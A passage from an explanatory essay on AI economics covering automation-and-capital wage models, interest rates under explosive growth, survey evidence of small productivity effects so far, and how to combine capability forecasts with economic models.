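With four units of capital, the wage rises at first as machines become able to do more tasks, because people concentrate on the remaining tasks and their work becomes scarce compared with everything else. The wage starts to fall once machines can do about 55% of tasks. At 80%, it is back at its starting level, even though machines still cannot do a fifth of tasks. Machines and people are then spread equally thinly over their tasks, so labour is no longer scarce. Output is five times as high as at the start, and the owners of capital receive four fifths of it. If machines become able to do still more tasks, some people keep doing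 those tasks alongside them, and a worker earns exactly what a unit of capital earns.

With nine units of capital, the wage when machines can do 80% of tasks is 3.2 instead of 1. In general, the wage is lowest when the share of tasks that machines can do reaches K/(K+1), where K is the amount of capital. More capital raises that threshold, and more automation brings the economy closer to it. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and capital accumulation.

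*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI (2024)* summarises four simulated scenarios for automation. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks in each period, wages and output both rise forever, at about the pace of the past century. If machines can do everything within 20 years, or within five, output grows up to ten times as fast, but wages collapse. Wages rise at first in the 20-year scenario, and the collapse comes before machines can do everything. In the fourth scenario, a burst of automation is followed by a long series of harder tasks. Wages collapse, then recover once the economy has built enough capital to make labour scarce again.

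Wages in this model depend on whether capital grows fast enough as machines learn new tasks. A closed model might help to forecast how fast machines learn those tasks, but it has no saving or investment, so it cannot show whether capital keeps up. Modellers justify holding compute fixed by arguing that software improves too fast for the economy to respond. If so, workers in the wage model do worse, because there is less time to build the machines that would keep labour scarce.

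Other additions to the model can raise or lower wages. A fixed supply of minerals or other natural resources slows growth and makes wages fall further. Automated research raises the returns to every input, including labour. If society reserves enough jobs for people, such as priest and judge, wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything. Slowing automation can also raise wages considerably, but society gives up a growing share of output.

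*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) describes the long run, when computers can do all economically valuable work. As the supply of compute grows, computers take over all the work that growth depends on, and people may keep some of the rest, such as hospitality or crafts. Wages approach the value of the compute that could replace a worker, and labour's share of GDP approaches zero.

Better software need not push wages towards zero, because it raises the value of each unit of compute as well as reducing the compute needed to replace a worker. Suppose output is a·(C·A + L), where C is the amount of compute, A is the number of AI workers each unit of compute can run, L is the number of people, and a is the output of each worker, human or AI. Doubling A halves the compute needed to replace a person and doubles what each unit of compute can earn, so the wage stays at a. If AI workers outnumber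 people by 99 to 1, people receive 1% of output, though none of them earns less than before. According to Fortune (2026), Restrepo concludes that average wages are higher after AGI than before it if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources.

In both models, workers end up earning what it would cost to replace them with a machine. The models differ on whether this is less than people earn today. In Korinek and Suh's simulations it is less, because automation removes the premium that scarce labour now earns.

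### Interest rates

Forecasts of AI capability also lead people to predict high interest rates. The usual argument uses the Ramsey rule, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey, which describes when people are willing to save. Somebody who expects to be much richer next year has little reason to give up spending this year, and so demands a high return. In its simplest form, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is

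i = h + γg,

where h is impatience, g is the expected growth rate of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If consumption grows by 1%, the value of a further unit falls by γ%. Savers need a return that makes up for this fall and for their impatience. The table sets h at 1%.

| Expected growth of consumption | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
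| 3% a year | 2.5% | 4% | 7% |
| 30% a year | 16% | 31% | 61% |

Explosive growth should therefore raise interest rates a lot, but how much depends on γ, which describes people's preferences and has nothing to do with AI. The formula also uses the growth rate of consumption, not GDP. If companies and governments put most of the extra output into chips and power stations, consumption may grow slowly for years while GDP soars.

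The interest rate also depends on the demand for capital. In the wage example with four units of capital, raising the share of tasks that machines can do from 50% to 80% raises the return on a unit of capital from 0.16 to 1. The higher return is a strong reason to borrow and build more machines, which then bring the return down. Forecasting interest rates therefore requires estimates of the pace of automation, the supply of savings and the time it takes to build capital.

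Long-term interest rates would rise ahead of explosive growth only if investors expected it. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish have used this reasoning to look for signs of AI in financial markets. They argue that expecting either explosive growth or human extinction should raise real interest rates, because both make saving less worthwhile.

Such signs may be faint. Suppose γ is 1 and investors see a 10% chance that consumption growth will jump from 3% to 30% a year for the last two years of a ten-year bond. The bond's real yield would be 4% if they expected no jump and 9.4% if they were certain of one. With a 10% chance, it is about 4.4%, and changes in government borrowing or monetary policy could easily hide the 0.4-point difference. Low long-term rates are therefore good evidence that investors are not confident of an imminent growth explosion, but weak evidence that they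 consider one impossible.

### The measured effect so far

Businesses report very little effect from AI so far. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). Although 69% of their firms use AI, the executives themselves use it for only about an hour and a half a week. As noted earlier, about nine in ten saw no effect over the previous three years. *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports an average productivity gain of 0.29%.

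If software efficiency tripled in each of those three years, it rose 27-fold. A productivity gain of 0.29% then implies an exponent x of about 0.0009, roughly a thousandth of the value in the simplest link. This estimate is a poor guide to the future. The survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026, before the latest models, and executives may not notice a gain of 1% or 2%. The effect of AI on output may also grow as firms learn to use it. The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, and to reduce employment by 0.7%. Employees expect it to increase employment by 0.5%.

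A more recent survey of 734 executives by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found that AI adoption is widespread but shallow, with most firms mainly buying subscriptions. An earlier version reported labour productivity gains that varied by sector and that executives expected to strengthen during 2026. The later version still describes a productivity paradox and suggests that revenue comes with a delay. It also finds that the typical firm has added little capital, unlike in earlier waves of technology. The amount of capital matters for wages in Korinek and Suh's model, but a survey of typical firms would miss most of the investment, because AI and cloud companies are making it in data centres.

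GDP may also be a poor measure of what people gain. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people how much money they would accept to give up AI chatbots for a time. The answers imply that chatbots are worth substantially more to their users than AI companies receive in revenue. GDP largely misses this difference because it counts what people pay. The difference is a gain to consumers, but companies cannot spend it on chips.

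Forecasts for the next ten years also differ. According to Jones and Tonetti, Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points. Over a decade, the first figure comes to less than 1% and the second to about 7%. Both are far below explosive growth, but they are based on what AI could do in about 2024 and do not cover the case where its capabilities accelerate.

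This evidence is consistent with a strong software loop. With μ at 0.01 and r at 1.2, output in the earlier table rises by less than a fifth in five years while software improves 2,900-fold. But small effects on GDP are strong evidence against the simplest link, and against treating a forecast of software as a forecast of output.

### Using a capability path in an economic model

A closed model can still supply one of the inputs to an economic forecast. Korinek and Suh's model, for example, takes the path of automation as given. A modeller could take a path for software efficiency, estimate which tasks AI can do at each level, and use the economic model to calculate investment, output and wages. Estimating which tasks AI can do is the hardest step. Tadepalli attempted it for AI research using time horizons, and covering the rest of the economy would require similar estimates for physical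 work, care and management.

The economic model has weaknesses too. *GATE* uses a single constant, σ, for how well AI and human labour replace each other, though its developers acknowledge that the real pattern is probably much more complex and changes over time. The model also leaves out laws that could reserve work for people such as lawyers and judges. A modeller should therefore run the same capability path with several values of σ and several rates of investment, and report how much the results vary.

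Closed models can also support conditional statements about timing. Suppose it becomes technically possible to automate a certain kind of office work once software efficiency has risen 100-fold. In the worked example with fixed chips, this takes 3.4 years after AI takes over research if r is 1.2, and 6.0 years if r is 0.8. If compute grows 2.6-fold a year instead, it takes 1.9 or 2.6 years, respectively. Adding this compute growth to the model brings the date forward and makes it much less sensitive to r, which nobody has measured well. This is the date when firms could start to automate the work, and how soon they would do so depends on their costs, customers and the law.
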